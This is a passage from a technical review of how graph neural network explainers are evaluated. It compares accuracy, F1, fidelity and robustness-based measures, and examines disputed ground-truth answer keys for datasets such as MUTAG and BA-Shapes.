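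The paper reports the average explanation size for the other two explainers, so their results can be used as a check. CF-GNNExplainer's figures imply about 94 candidates, and CF²'s imply about 111. The figures for three of the four explainers, all but Gem, therefore imply an empty score of 94% to 95%.

Tan and colleagues may have tested Gem on different nodes from the other three explainers. They also report how often the GNN keeps its prediction when it sees only the explanation. On Tree-Cycles, the other three explainers score 59.72%, 31.94% and 81.94%, which are exactly 43, 23 and 59 out of 72. A 20% test set of the 360 ring nodes would contain 72 nodes. Gem's 29.89% is not a whole number out of 72 but fits 26 out of 87. If Gem's test nodes on BA-Shapes had larger computation graphs, that alone would raise its accuracy. Gem scores 1.2 points above the empty score implied by its own figures,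 and CF² scores 1.8 points above the one implied by its figures, so Gem's lead in accuracy may not reflect better explanations.

The accuracies on Mutag0 also don't fit the size of the molecules, which have 32.5 edges on average. GNNExplainer's six wrong edges should lower its accuracy to about 81%, before counting the edges it misses. The reported 96.96% is possible only with about 200 candidates or more. Tan and colleagues probably also counted pairs of atoms with no bond between them, which an explainer that selects existing edges always gets right. Similarly, the accuracies of the six-edge explainers on Tree-Cycles imply just over 50 candidates, although Lucic and colleagues counted an average of 19 edges.

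*BetaExplainer* contains a real case of an empty explanation scoring well on accuracy. It compared the new explainer with GNNExplainer and SubgraphX on simulated gene data, and all three had similar accuracy. But SubgraphX's best explanations contained no edges, so its accuracy came entirely from the edges it correctly left out. The F1 scores differed more, with BetaExplainer significantly ahead.

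### What the paper concludes

Tan and colleagues conclude that CF² performs best overall because it has the highest F1 on all three datasets and the highest accuracy on two. They call Gem's 0.62% lead in accuracy on BA-Shapes minor (the percentage is relative; the gap is 0.60 points) and note that Gem had the advantage of being given the true size.

The CF² paper also concludes that explainers designed to preserve the prediction, such as GNNExplainer, cover more of the motif, while those designed to change it are more precise but less complete. The scores fit this description, but the explainers also returned different numbers of edges. On Tree-Cycles and Mutag0, GNNExplainer was required to return about twice as many edges as CF-GNNExplainer, which sets its own number. Returning more edges tends by itself to raise recall and lower precision. Keeping only as many of GNNExplainer's top-ranked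 edges as CF-GNNExplainer returned would show how much of the difference remains.

On BA-Shapes, the explanations are nearly equal in size, and CF-GNNExplainer's advantage in precision depends on how precision is averaged. Its recall of 54.11% corresponds to 3.25 true edges per explanation. It returns an average of 5.79 edges, so its pooled precision is 56%, below GNNExplainer's 60%. The printed 67.19% is apparently the average of the individual explanations' precisions, which gives a correct one-edge explanation the same weight as a poor ten-edge one.

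Finally, Tan and colleagues use the table to validate a score that needs no ground truth. It combines how often the explanation alone preserves the prediction with how often removing the explanation changes it. This score ranks the four explainers in the same order as F1 on every dataset. On BA-Shapes and Mutag0, however, its rank correlation with accuracy (Kendall's τ) is only 0.66, because the two measures order one pair of explainers differently. How well the new score agrees with the ground truth therefore depends on whether F1 or accuracy is used.

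### How much one table can establish

The table is weak evidence that CF² is the best of the four explainers. It comes from the paper that introduced CF², and that paper adjusts one of CF²'s settings for each dataset and reports no standard deviations for the scores. The test sets are also small. For six-edge GNNExplainer explanations, Himmelhuber and colleagues found that the standard deviation of recall across nodes was 0.13 to 0.21. If the scores here vary as much, an average over about 70 nodes has a standard error of roughly two points, so CF²'s lead of 2.45 points over Gem in F1 on BA-Shapes could be chance.

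Other groups' results are less favourable to CF². In the NSEG comparison, CF² had a lower top-K match rate than CF-GNNExplainer on Tree-Cycles. When testing their completion-aware explainer on BA-2motifs, Villia and colleagues measured a motif proximity of 0.59 for CF² and 0.60 for random edits.

The table is better evidence that the choice of measure matters, because any unfair tuning affects all four columns. Even so, both swaps between accuracy and F1 involve Gem, whose figures are the least certain. Gem's scores on Mutag0 are also inconsistent with its stated explanation size of 15 edges. At that size, its precision and recall would imply about 20 true edges per molecule, whereas GNNExplainer's imply about ten. The swaps between precision and recall are more certain, since most of them involve only the other three explainers.

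Those swaps help explain why two papers seem to disagree. Lucic and colleagues report that CF-GNNExplainer beats GNNExplainer on accuracy on all three of their datasets, but in the CF² paper, GNNExplainer has the higher accuracy on all three datasets. Lucic and colleagues' accuracy is probably the average share of removed edges that lie in the motif, which is a form of precision. CF-GNNExplainer also has the higher precision on all three datasets in the CF² paper.

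Verma and colleagues left GNNExplainer out of their experiments, saying that both CF² and CF-GNNExplainer had outperformed it. In the CF² table, CF-GNNExplainer outperforms GNNExplainer on precision but not on accuracy, recall or F1, so part of their reason for leaving out this baseline depends on the choice of measure.

### Other papers that report several measures

Three other papers report two or more ground-truth measures for the same sets of explanations. The table shows how many pairs of explainers change order between two of the measures. Ties don't count as changes.

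| Paper | Measures compared | Pairs in a different order |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Accuracy and F1 | 2 of 18 |
| *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* | F1 or AMI, and ROC AUC | 28 of 288 |
| *Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Detection* | Accuracy and F1 | 8 of 84 |
| *B-cos GNNs* | Jaccard index and ROC AUC | 2 of 18 |

About one pair in ten changes order in each paper. Most of the changes are between explainers with similar scores, but some are large.

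*Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* (2024) compares nine explainers on eight datasets, giving each explainer the true size of the answer. It reports F1 for graphs with one motif and adjusted mutual information (AMI) for graphs with several. AMI also measures whether the explainer separates the motifs. The paper's own explainer, MAGE, ranks first on both measures for seven datasets. On the eighth, a set of molecules containing benzene rings, MAGE leads on AMI (0.917 against 0.789), while GradCAM, a gradient-based method, leads on ROC AUC (0.964 against 0.959).

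Among lower-ranked explainers, the measures can produce opposite rankings. On graphs containing houses or grids, PGExplainer has a slightly higher AMI than GNNExplainer, 0.170 against 0.148. Its ROC AUC is 0.002, against 0.532 for GNNExplainer, so PGExplainer ranked nearly every true edge below nearly every other edge. This may be partly because the paper computes ROC AUC on edges, while F1 measures overlap between nodes and AMI compares groups of nodes.

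The size of a method's lead also depends on the measure. On a dataset of handwritten digits, MAGE beats the best baseline by 126% on F1 and by 18% on ROC AUC.

*Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Detection* (2024) applies seven explainers to GNNs that look for security flaws in computer code. The correct answer is the set of statements that programmers deleted or changed to fix the flaw. The paper counts an explanation as correct if it "encompasses" these statements and calls the share of correct explanations accuracy. Although "encompasses" literally means including all the statements, one must be enough, at least in some cases. If all were required, accuracy could never exceed average recall, but the paper's own explainer, CFExplainer, has an accuracy of 61.23% and a recall of 42.84% on one of the GNNs.

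This lenient rule produces accuracies three or four times as high as the F1 scores. CFExplainer's precision on the same GNN is 13.84%, so about one in seven of the statements it returns belongs to the answer. Accuracy and F1 rank all seven explainers in the same order for that GNN. For another GNN, GNNExplainer falls from third on accuracy to fifth on F1, and GradCAM rises from sixth to third.

*B-cos GNNs* provides a more recent example. On BA-2motifs, GNNExplainer has a slightly higher Jaccard index than Integrated Gradients (0.57 against 0.54) but a lower ROC AUC (0.82 against 0.89) when both explain the same kind of GNN. The reversal is uncertain because the difference in the Jaccard index is small compared with the standard deviations across five runs (0.14 and 0.12). On the paper's two other datasets, one of molecules and one of handwritten digits, the two measures rank all the explainers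 in the same order.

Similar disagreements appear when researchers use GNN explainers on other kinds of network. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) adapts PGExplainer to find circuits in transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. A circuit is a small set of connections between the network's components that is enough to reproduce a particular behaviour. The paper compares eight methods on 16 test cases with known circuits.

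PGExplainer's median ROC AUC was 0.950, the second highest. When it could return no more edges than the true circuit contained, its median precision was 0.500 and its median recall was 0.487. ACDC, a method designed for transformers, had a slightly lower ROC AUC but a precision of 0.708 and a recall of 0.562.

The ranking also changed when the researchers calculated ROC AUC differently. Their main results use only ten points on the curve, one for each permitted circuit size. When they used every available threshold instead, PGExplainer's median fell from 0.950 to 0.887, dropping it from second place to fifth, and ACDC moved into first.

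## Accuracy as keeping the model's prediction

The scores so far compare an explanation with a known answer, which researchers rarely have for real graphs. Without one, they can delete everything outside the explanation, run the GNN on what is left, and check whether its prediction stays the same. Some papers call the share of unchanged predictions "accuracy" too.

### Predictive accuracy at a fixed size

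Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforced Causal Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, call this share predictive accuracy. Their explainer, RC-Explainer, builds an explanation by adding one edge at a time. A selection ratio μ sets the share of the graph's edges that the explanation contains:

ACC(μ) = average over all graphs of 1[f(G) = f(G_K)]

Here f(G) is the class that the GNN predicts for the whole graph G, and G_K contains only the K highest-ranked edges, where K is μ times the number of edges, rounded up. The term 1[...] equals 1 if the GNN predicts the same class for G_K as for G, and 0 otherwise. Without a size limit, an explanation could always pass this test by including the whole graph.

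The formula uses the GNN's original prediction, not the correct label. If the GNN misclassifies a graph and makes the same mistake on the explanation, the explanation counts as a success.

Wang and colleagues tested seven explainers on three datasets. Mutagenicity contains the 4,337 molecules used to test PGExplainer. REDDIT-MULTI-5K contains social networks from five kinds of online community, and Visual Genome contains graphs of the objects in photographs of five kinds of scene. At a ratio of 10%, the explanation of an average-sized graph has 4 edges in Mutagenicity, 60 in REDDIT-MULTI-5K and 2 in Visual Genome.

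They also plotted accuracy curves for ratios from 10% to 100% and reported the area under each curve. Every curve ends at an accuracy of 1, where the explanation is the whole graph.

| Explainer | Mutagenicity, 10% | Mutagenicity, area | REDDIT, 10% | REDDIT, area | Visual Genome, 10% | Visual Genome, area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA | 0.568 | 0.767 | 0.158 | 0.362 | 0.695 | 0.829 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.608 | 0.764 | 0.158 | 0.399 | 0.894 | 0.917 |
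| GNNExplainer | 0.607 | 0.872 | 0.125 | 0.429 | 0.735 | 0.802 |
| PGExplainer | 0.674 | 0.899 | 0.175 | 0.412 | 0.580 | 0.757 |
| CXPlain | 0.868 | 0.886 | 0.279 | 0.439 | 0.578 | 0.775 |
| PGM-Explainer | 0.603 | 0.737 | 0.300 | 0.377 | 0.535 | 0.754 |
| RC-Explainer | 0.986 | 0.964 | 0.472 | 0.521 | 0.976 | 0.901 |

SA and Grad-CAM use gradients, and CXPlain estimates how much the prediction suffers when an edge is missing.

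RC-Explainer has the highest accuracy at 10% on all three datasets, but Grad-CAM has the larger area on Visual Genome. The order changes more among the lower ranks. On REDDIT, GNNExplainer rises from last at 10% to third by area, while PGM-Explainer drops from second to sixth.

The paper's text misstates two REDDIT results. It gives RC-Explainer's area as 0.901, which is the Visual Genome figure, and its lead at 10% as 25.51%. In the table, RC-Explainer scores 0.472 at 10% against 0.300, a lead of 57%, or 17 percentage points.

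A larger explanation can keep fewer predictions. On Visual Genome, RC-Explainer's accuracy drops steeply between explanation sizes of 10% and 20%. In one photograph of surfing, the edge "surfboard on water" is almost enough to recover the prediction, but RC-Explainer then adds the unconnected edge "footprint on sand". Wang and colleagues think additions like this cause the drop.

RC-Explainer also has an advantage in this test. During training, its reward goes up by 1 when the selected edges produce the original prediction and down by 1 when they don't. This objective is close to the score that Wang and colleagues use to evaluate it. High scores are therefore weaker evidence of good explanations for RC-Explainer than for an explainer with a different objective.

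### Other names for the same test

In the CF² paper, Tan and colleagues call the share of predictions that survive on the explanation alone the "probability of sufficiency". Other papers measure "fidelity", for which Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, give two standard definitions:

Fid− = average of [P(y | whole graph) − P(y | explanation alone)]

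Fid+ = average of [P(y | whole graph) − P(y | graph without the explanation)]

P is the probability that the GNN assigns to class y. A good explanation has a low Fid−, because it preserves the prediction on its own, and a high Fid+, because removing it lowers that probability.

Fid− equals 1 minus predictive accuracy when y is the class that the GNN originally predicted and the evaluator replaces each probability with 1 if the GNN predicts y and 0 if it doesn't. RC-Explainer's accuracy of 0.986 on Mutagenicity would then be a Fid− of 0.014.

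Fid− and predictive accuracy can give conflicting results if y is the correct label. Suppose a GNN classifies 80 of 100 graphs correctly. With only the explanations as input, 20 of its correct predictions become wrong and its 20 wrong predictions become correct. It still classifies 80 graphs correctly, so Fid− is 0, the same as for perfect explanations. But only 60 predictions stayed the same, so predictive accuracy is 0.60.

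| Name | What the GNN receives | What the score measures | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive accuracy (Wang and colleagues) | Explanation alone | Share of predictions that stay the same | High |
| Probability of sufficiency (Tan and colleagues) | Explanation alone | Share of predictions that stay the same | High |
| Fid− (Zheng and colleagues) | Explanation alone | Drop in probability | Low |
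| Fid+ (Zheng and colleagues) | Graph without the explanation | Drop in probability | High |
| Fidelity (Lucic and colleagues) | Graph without the explanation | Share of predictions that stay the same | Low |
| Validity (Villia and colleagues) | Graph after the counterfactual edits | Share of predictions that change | High |

The scores also depend on how part of a graph is removed. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (Bajaj, Chu and colleagues, 2021) points out that SubgraphX's original evaluation removed an explanation by setting its nodes' features to 0. The edges stayed in place, so those nodes could still pass messages between their neighbours. When Bajaj and colleagues blocked the messages as well, SubgraphX's fidelity fell considerably.

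### Keeping the prediction and finding the motif

An explanation can keep the prediction even if it contains none of the motif, or fail to keep it despite containing the whole motif. Suppose a GNN classifies 25-edge graphs by whether they contain a house or a ring. It predicts "house" if a graph has at least ten edges and contains a triangle, and "ring" otherwise. The only triangles are in the houses.

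| True motif | Explanation | Recall | Prediction from the explanation | Prediction kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | Five edges outside the ring | 0 | Ring | Yes |
| House | All six edges of the house | 1 | Ring | No |
| House | The triangle and seven edges outside the house | 0.50 | House | Yes |

The five irrelevant edges pass because "ring" is the GNN's default answer for small graphs. The complete house fails because it is too small.

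Something similar may happen with real molecules. Wang and colleagues found that RC-Explainer tends to select carbon–hydrogen bonds to explain why a molecule is harmless. They consider this reasonable, because the GNN doesn't classify such fragments as mutagenic. But mutagenic molecules contain these bonds too, so a chemist can learn little from them about why one molecule is safe and another is not.

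Part of a motif can also be enough to keep the model's prediction. For one mutagenic molecule, Wang and colleagues gave the GNN one of the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds in a nitro group, and it predicted "mutagenic" with probability 0.72. With two such bonds, the probability was 0.95.

Himmelhuber and colleagues saw the same effect on BA-Shapes. For the left shoulder of a house, the whole house gave the correct prediction in nearly all cases, but so did the square (four of the six edges) and the triangle (three of the six).

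They also counted how often the label flips, which happens when the GNN predicts one class from the full computation graph and another from the final explanation. On BA-Shapes, they report flip rates of 19% for GNNExplainer, 39% for CF-GNNExplainer and 18% for PGExplainer, which correspond to predictive accuracies of 0.81, 0.61 and 0.82.

The figure for CF-GNNExplainer is not a fair criticism, because a counterfactual method is not designed to find edges that preserve the prediction. Himmelhuber and colleagues may also have taken the 39% from the CF-GNNExplainer paper and misread it as a flip rate. That paper reports 39% as the method's fidelity on BA-Shapes, which is the proportion of predictions that stay the same.

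For nodes at the top of a house, 66% of GNNExplainer's six-edge explanations change the predicted label. If the overall rate of 19% weights the five positions in a house equally, these nodes account for about 13 of the 19 percentage points. GNNExplainer's recall was also highest for these nodes, so its explanations failed to keep the prediction most often at the position where they best matched the house.

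Himmelhuber and colleagues recommend checking whether each explanation flips the label and, if it does, moving on to the next-best one. This would help users, but every explanation that passed would have a predictive accuracy of 1, so researchers could no longer use the score to compare explainers.

### Confidence and stability

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From GNNs to Trees*, give a trained GNN the explanation and use its confidence as "explanation accuracy". They don't specify whether this is the confidence in the original class or in whichever class the GNN now prefers. Even if it is the original class, confidence can rank explainers differently from predictive accuracy. Suppose two explainers each explain three predictions in a two-class task:

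| Explainer | Probability of the original class | Predictive accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| D | 0.99, 0.99, 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.79 |

C keeps every prediction, but only just. D loses one of the three and still has the higher average confidence.

High confidence doesn't mean the GNN is right either. On ENZYMES, a dataset of proteins, Yang and colleagues' method has an explanation accuracy of 86.53%, although none of the 13 models in the paper classifies more than 61.34% of the proteins correctly. Yang and colleagues also measure how similar explanations are to the ground truth on artificial graphs, but they call this "consistency".

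Bajaj and colleagues use "node accuracy" to mean how stable an explanation is when noise is added to the graph. Their RCExplainer is unrelated to Wang and colleagues' RC-Explainer. They add noise by changing node features and adding or deleting edges, and keep the noisy copy only if the GNN's prediction is unchanged. They then explain both graphs and compare the k most important nodes in each, for k = 2, 4 and 8. The explanation of the original graph serves as the "ground truth", so an explainer that always returned the same wrong nodes would have perfect node accuracy.

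For explainers that score edges, Bajaj and colleagues give each node the score of its highest-scoring edge. The two endpoints of the top edge therefore rank first, so with k = 2 the test compares only the top edges of the two explanations.

They also measure stability by ROC AUC, treating the top eight edges of the original explanation as the positives. GNNExplainer scores well below 1 even without noise, because it gives different explanations for the same graph when run twice.

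Another table in the paper reports "AUC" and "Acc" on graphs with planted motifs, but the accompanying description explains only AUC. The Acc figures for CF-GNNExplainer come from the CF-GNNExplainer paper, where accuracy is probably a form of precision. RCExplainer's figures are higher (0.973 on BA-Shapes, 0.993 on Tree-Cycles and 0.974 on Tree-Grid), but the comparison is valid only if Bajaj and colleagues calculated them in the same way.

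### Graphs unlike the training data

The main objection to predictive accuracy is that a GNN may behave unpredictably on a small fragment because it was trained on whole graphs. Such a fragment is out-of-distribution, meaning that it differs from the training data. In MUTAG, for example, an explanation consisting of one NO₂ group has two edges, far fewer than a whole molecule. Zheng and colleagues argue that training makes a GNN accurate only on typical graphs, so its output for such a fragment may not reflect the evidence in it.

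A score may be low because the explanations lack the important edges, or because the GNN can't handle a graph that has lost 90% of its edges. On REDDIT, for example, the GNN keeps fewer than half of its predictions even with the edges RC-Explainer chooses.

A high score can also mislead. *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations for Graph Neural Networks via Robustness Analysis* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2023) gives the example of a molecule that is mutagenic because of an NH₂ group. An explanation containing only a harmless carbon–chlorine bond misses that group, but the GNN still predicts "mutagenic" when given the bond alone.

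Tai and colleagues' results for self-interpretable GNNs also support the objection. Their correction changes the edge scores, and they warn that this makes ACC, the classification accuracy on the explanation, unreliable until the model has adapted to the new explanations. They therefore trained only the final classifier for ten more epochs (passes through the training data) and left the part that produces the explanations unchanged.

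For a model called CAL on BA-2motifs, extra training of the classifier raised accuracy from 92.2% to 99.8%. The ROC AUC of the explanations stayed at 98.71%, so the whole gain came from the classifier. Accuracy had varied widely between runs before the extra training (a standard deviation of 11 points), so some of the gain may have come from repairing badly trained classifiers rather than adapting them to unusual graphs.

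Evaluators can't always retrain the GNN, and a retrained GNN is not quite the model that the explainer explained. They can instead use a generative model to complete the fragment into a realistic graph. Fang and colleagues object that such a model would copy biases in the data. In their dataset, every molecule with chlorine also has an NH₂ group, so the model would tend to add NH₂ to the carbon–chlorine bond. The bond would then get credit for a group that the explanation missed.

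### Removing less of the graph

Fang and colleagues' own measure, OAR, leaves most of the graph in place. It keeps the explanation fixed and makes random changes to the edges elsewhere. If the explanation contains what the GNN relies on, these changes should have little effect on the prediction. The calculation has four steps:

1. Train a second neural network to reconstruct graphs from the dataset.
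2. Create many altered copies of the graph, adding and deleting edges only outside the explanation.
3. Run the GNN on each copy, and give less weight to copies that the second network reconstructs badly, since these are probably unlike the training data.
4. Compare the weighted average of the GNN's outputs with its original output. The closer they are, the better the explanation.

A faster version, SimOAR, leaves out the second network and limits the number of changes instead. Fang and colleagues recommend it over OAR because it is also easier to understand. Users of OAR have to trust a second neural network to evaluate explanations of the first.

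Two measures were tested on datasets with known answers. These were removal, the usual test on the explanation alone, and DSE, which uses a generative model. Six explainers were ranked by recall, and the measures were then checked for how well they reproduced that ranking.

| Dataset | Removal | DSE | OAR | SimOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA3 (artificial graphs) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| TR3 (artificial graphs) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
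| MNIST-sp (handwritten digits) | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| MUTAG (molecules) | 0.73 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

These values, which Fang and colleagues call Kendall's τ, match the share of explainer pairs that both measures put in the same order. Six explainers form 15 pairs, and 0.73 is 11 of the 15. A random ranking would therefore average 0.5, rather than the 0 that means no relationship in Kendall's τ, and the removal test scores below 0.5 on MNIST-sp. On BA3, the removal test puts GNNExplainer first, although SA has the highest recall (88%, against 77% for GNNExplainer).

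Six explainers are a small sample, so Fang and colleagues also scored random subgraphs with different levels of recall. Among the subgraphs with high recall, the removal score fell as recall increased.

Fang and colleagues use "accuracy" in two senses. In their introduction, it refers to whether the model makes the same prediction when given only the explanation. In their discussion of related work, it covers precision and recall, and they class OAR as a measure of "faithfulness" rather than accuracy.

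Zheng and colleagues' robust fidelity also removes only part of the graph, but it uses no second network and adds no edges. Their version of Fid− keeps the explanation and retains each edge outside it with probability α₂. Their version of Fid+ removes each edge of the explanation with probability α₁. Setting α₂ = 0 and α₁ = 1 gives the original measures. They used α₂ = 0.9 and α₁ = 0.1 in their experiments and averaged over 50 random samples.

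For a six-edge explanation in a graph of 100 edges, the original Fid− gives the GNN only those six edges. The robust version also keeps each of the other 94 edges with probability 0.9, so the GNN receives about 91 edges on average. The resulting graph looks much more normal, but the scores of good and bad explanations differ less. If an explanation misses a six-edge motif entirely, all six motif edges still survive in 0.9⁶ = 53% of the samples, so the GNN will often keep its prediction.

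To test the measure, Zheng and colleagues damaged correct explanations by removing some motif edges and adding irrelevant ones. They then calculated the rank correlation between each measure and the edit distance, which is the number of edge changes that separate an explanation from the motif. A perfect Fid− would have a correlation of 1, because it should rise as explanations get worse.

| Dataset | GCN, original Fid− | GCN, robust Fid− | GIN, original Fid− | GIN, robust Fid− |
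|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | −0.210 | 0.990 | −0.229 | 1.000 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.457 | 1.000 | −1.000 | −0.993 |
| BA-2motifs | 0.819 | 1.000 | 0.905 | 1.000 |
| MUTAG | −0.276 | 1.000 | 0.886 | 1.000 |

The original Fid− has the wrong sign in four of the eight cases, so it tends to favour worse explanations there. The robust version is nearly perfect in seven cases and almost completely reversed in the eighth, GIN on Tree-Grid. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GIN, which was designed to classify whole graphs, generalises poorly on this node-classification task.

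The test is easier than it looks because Zheng and colleagues calculated each correlation with the share of added irrelevant edges held fixed, then averaged the results. The correlations show whether a measure detects missing motif edges, but not whether it penalises superfluous ones. Robust fidelity does not penalise them, and an explanation consisting of the whole graph still gets the best possible Fid−, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge.

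Both groups also validate their measures against planted or human-chosen answers. This is reasonable if the GNN relies on the whole motif. But if the GNN recognises a house by its triangle alone, a measure that faithfully reflects the GNN should rate the triangle as highly as the whole house, and so it would agree less with recall.

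## When the answer key itself is in doubt

Any score that compares an explanation with a known answer depends on which edges the evaluators mark as true. Two papers can apply the same formula to a dataset of the same name and still measure different things if their answer keys differ. A key can also be wrong for a particular GNN if that GNN learned to predict from something other than the marked edges.

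### Two keys for the same molecules

The molecule dataset MUTAG has at least two answer keys. Luo and colleagues count the chemical groups NH₂ and NO₂ as the answer and score only the mutagenic molecules. Tan and colleagues, who introduced CF², reject this key. They argue that NH₂ has very little influence in these data, and that only a benzene ring (six carbon atoms) with an NO₂ group on it separates the two classes.

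The choice of key changes which bonds count as true in 4-nitroaniline, a benzene ring with an NO₂ group on one side and an NH₂ group on the other. The molecule has 16 bonds: six in the ring, four from the ring to hydrogen atoms, one from the ring to each group, and two inside each group. If the bonds joining the groups to the ring don't count, four bonds are true under the first key: the two N–O bonds and the two N–H bonds. Nine are true under the second key: the six ring bonds, the bond from the ring to NO₂, and the two N–O bonds.

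| Explanation | Key | Precision | Recall | F1 | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NH₂ and NO₂ (4 bonds) | NH₂ and NO₂ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| NH₂ and NO₂ (4 bonds) | Benzene–NO₂ | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Benzene–NO₂ (9 bonds) | NH₂ and NO₂ | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Benzene–NO₂ (9 bonds) | Benzene–NO₂ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| NO₂ only (2 bonds) | NH₂ and NO₂ | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
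| NO₂ only (2 bonds) | Benzene–NO₂ | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.61 |

An explanation that is perfect under one answer key has a ROC AUC slightly below chance under the other. This could affect the comparison between GNNExplainer and PGExplainer. Luo and colleagues treated the carbon rings in GNNExplainer's explanations as mistakes, but a benzene ring with an NO₂ group would be correct under the second key. The CF² experiments can't show whether the comparison would change, because they leave out PGExplainer.

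The two papers also differ in which molecules they score. Tan and colleagues write that Luo and colleagues removed the mutagenic molecules that contain neither group, but the PGExplainer paper does not mention this filter. Without it, some of the scored molecules would have no true edges.

### The case against NH₂

Tan and colleagues base their claim about NH₂ mainly on a 1991 study by Asim Kumar Debnath and co-authors, which they credit as the source of the data. They report that NH₂ becomes fully mutagenic only after microsomal activation, a chemical change caused by liver enzymes, and that the dataset covers only tests without it.

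MUTAG's 4,337 molecules probably don't come from the Debnath study. According to its title, the study covers only aromatic and heteroaromatic nitro compounds, but by Tan and colleagues' own count, only 531 of the 4,337 molecules contain a benzene ring with an NO₂ group. Luo and colleagues instead credit the dataset to a graph repository published in 2008, though they also cite the Debnath study in support of their own answer key. A much smaller dataset of 188 molecules, also called MUTAG, does come from the Debnath study, and the shared name may have caused the confusion. The study's test conditions may therefore not apply to the larger dataset.

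Tan and colleagues also cite the paper that introduced Gem, which found that the presence of NH₂ correlates very weakly with the class labels. This argument doesn't depend on where the molecules came from, and it is better evidence that NH₂ is a poor choice of answer.

The case for benzene–NO₂ as the only useful structure is weaker. Tan and colleagues count the molecules as follows:

| | With benzene–NO₂ | Without it | Total |
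|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenic | 448 | 1,953 | 2,401 |
| Not mutagenic | 83 | 1,853 | 1,936 |

Of the molecules that contain benzene–NO₂, 84% are mutagenic, compared with 55% of all molecules. But only 19% of the mutagenic molecules contain it, so something else must make the other 81% mutagenic. A rule that predicted "mutagenic" only for molecules with benzene–NO₂ would be right for 2,301 of the 4,337 molecules, or 53%, while always predicting "mutagenic" would be right for 55%. A GNN that does much better than both on the full dataset must use other structures too.

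To avoid this problem, Tan and colleagues built Mutag0, a dataset that keeps only the 448 mutagenic molecules with benzene–NO₂ and the 1,853 non-mutagenic ones without it, so the structure predicts the class perfectly. This makes the answer key much more defensible, but the dataset leaves out four fifths of the mutagenic molecules.

Even on Mutag0, the GNN may not use the whole structure. If few of the harmless molecules contain NO₂, the NO₂ group alone would separate the classes almost as well, and training would do little to make the GNN rely on the ring too. In the RC-Explainer paper's result described earlier, a single N–O bond was enough for a prediction of "mutagenic", which suggests that GNNs do learn such partial cues.

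### Whether the GNN uses the planted motif

Artificial graphs avoid disputes about chemistry, because the researchers decide what determines the labels. In a catalogue of explanation metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, agreement with the answer key measures "fidelity" if the way the data were generated uniquely defines the rationale, and "plausibility" if the key comes from human judgment or a rule of thumb. This fidelity is unrelated to Fid− and Fid+. By these definitions, BA-Shapes would test fidelity and MUTAG would test plausibility.

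A GNN may learn to predict the labels without using the ground-truth explanation. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for GNN explanations, notes that it isn't always clear whether a model used the ground truth in its decision. The *Zorro* paper compares collecting a true explanation to asking the trained model "what it was thinking about", which is impossible.

A GNN could identify most ring nodes in Tree-Cycles just by counting their neighbours. In a binary tree, most inner nodes have three neighbours and the leaves have one. In a six-node ring, five nodes have two neighbours and the sixth, which connects to the tree, has three. In the 871-node version of the dataset, labelling every node with two neighbours as a ring node would misclassify the 60 connecting nodes, the root of the tree and the roughly 30 leaves that have a ring attached. If we ignore the random noise edges, it would still be right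 for about 90% of nodes. For a GNN that used this rule, the correct explanation for classifying a node as part of a ring would be the node's two edges, which have a recall of only 0.33 against the six-edge ring.

Himmelhuber and colleagues looked for this kind of mismatch on BA-Shapes by measuring entropy, which is how widely the GNN spreads its probability over the classes. Entropy is 0 when the GNN puts all its probability on one class, and with four classes it is at most 1.39 (using natural logarithms). GNNExplainer and PGExplainer both search for subgraphs that give low entropy. If the house contains everything the GNN relies on, removing the rest of the computation graph should not raise the entropy.

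For nodes at the shoulder of a house, the entropy was 0.93 with the whole computation graph and 0.96 with the house alone. The explainers' objective favors lower entropy, so by that measure the house is not the best possible answer. But the difference is small and may only reflect how the GNN responds to an unfamiliar input, since it never saw an isolated house in training.

The smaller motifs are stronger evidence. As described earlier, the GNN usually classified a left-shoulder node correctly from the triangle or the square alone. The triangle has three edges and the square has four, and they share one. The next table shows the F1 score of each shape when another shape is the answer key.

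| Explanation | House as key | Triangle as key | Square as key |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Triangle | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Square | 0.80 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

If the answer key is the house, an explainer that returns the square scores higher than one that returns the triangle. But if the GNN actually relies on the triangle, the lower-scoring explainer is exactly right and the higher-scoring one is mostly wrong.

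These predictions show that either shape alone is enough, but not which shape the GNN uses in the full graph. The GNN might respond to both, or to whichever is present.

### Searching for the right motif

Himmelhuber and colleagues propose searching for the motif that the GNN responds to, instead of assuming it is the planted one. Evaluators would run the GNN on candidate motifs and use the one with the best result as the ground truth.

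A search that picks the motif with the lowest entropy risks circularity because it uses the same criterion as GNNExplainer. Scoring GNNExplainer against the result would partly test how well it optimises its own objective, and would put a counterfactual explainer, which has a different objective, at a disadvantage. The search also depends on the GNN's output for small fragments, which may be unreliable because the fragments are unlike the graphs in the training data.

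A procedure for selecting the motif would also need a rule for near-ties. If the triangle, the square and the house all give the right prediction, choosing the smallest would pick the triangle, while choosing the one with the lowest entropy might pick another shape. Evaluators could reduce the circularity by selecting a motif with one test and confirming it with another, such as altering the motif inside whole graphs and checking whether the prediction changes.

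### Faber and colleagues' pitfalls

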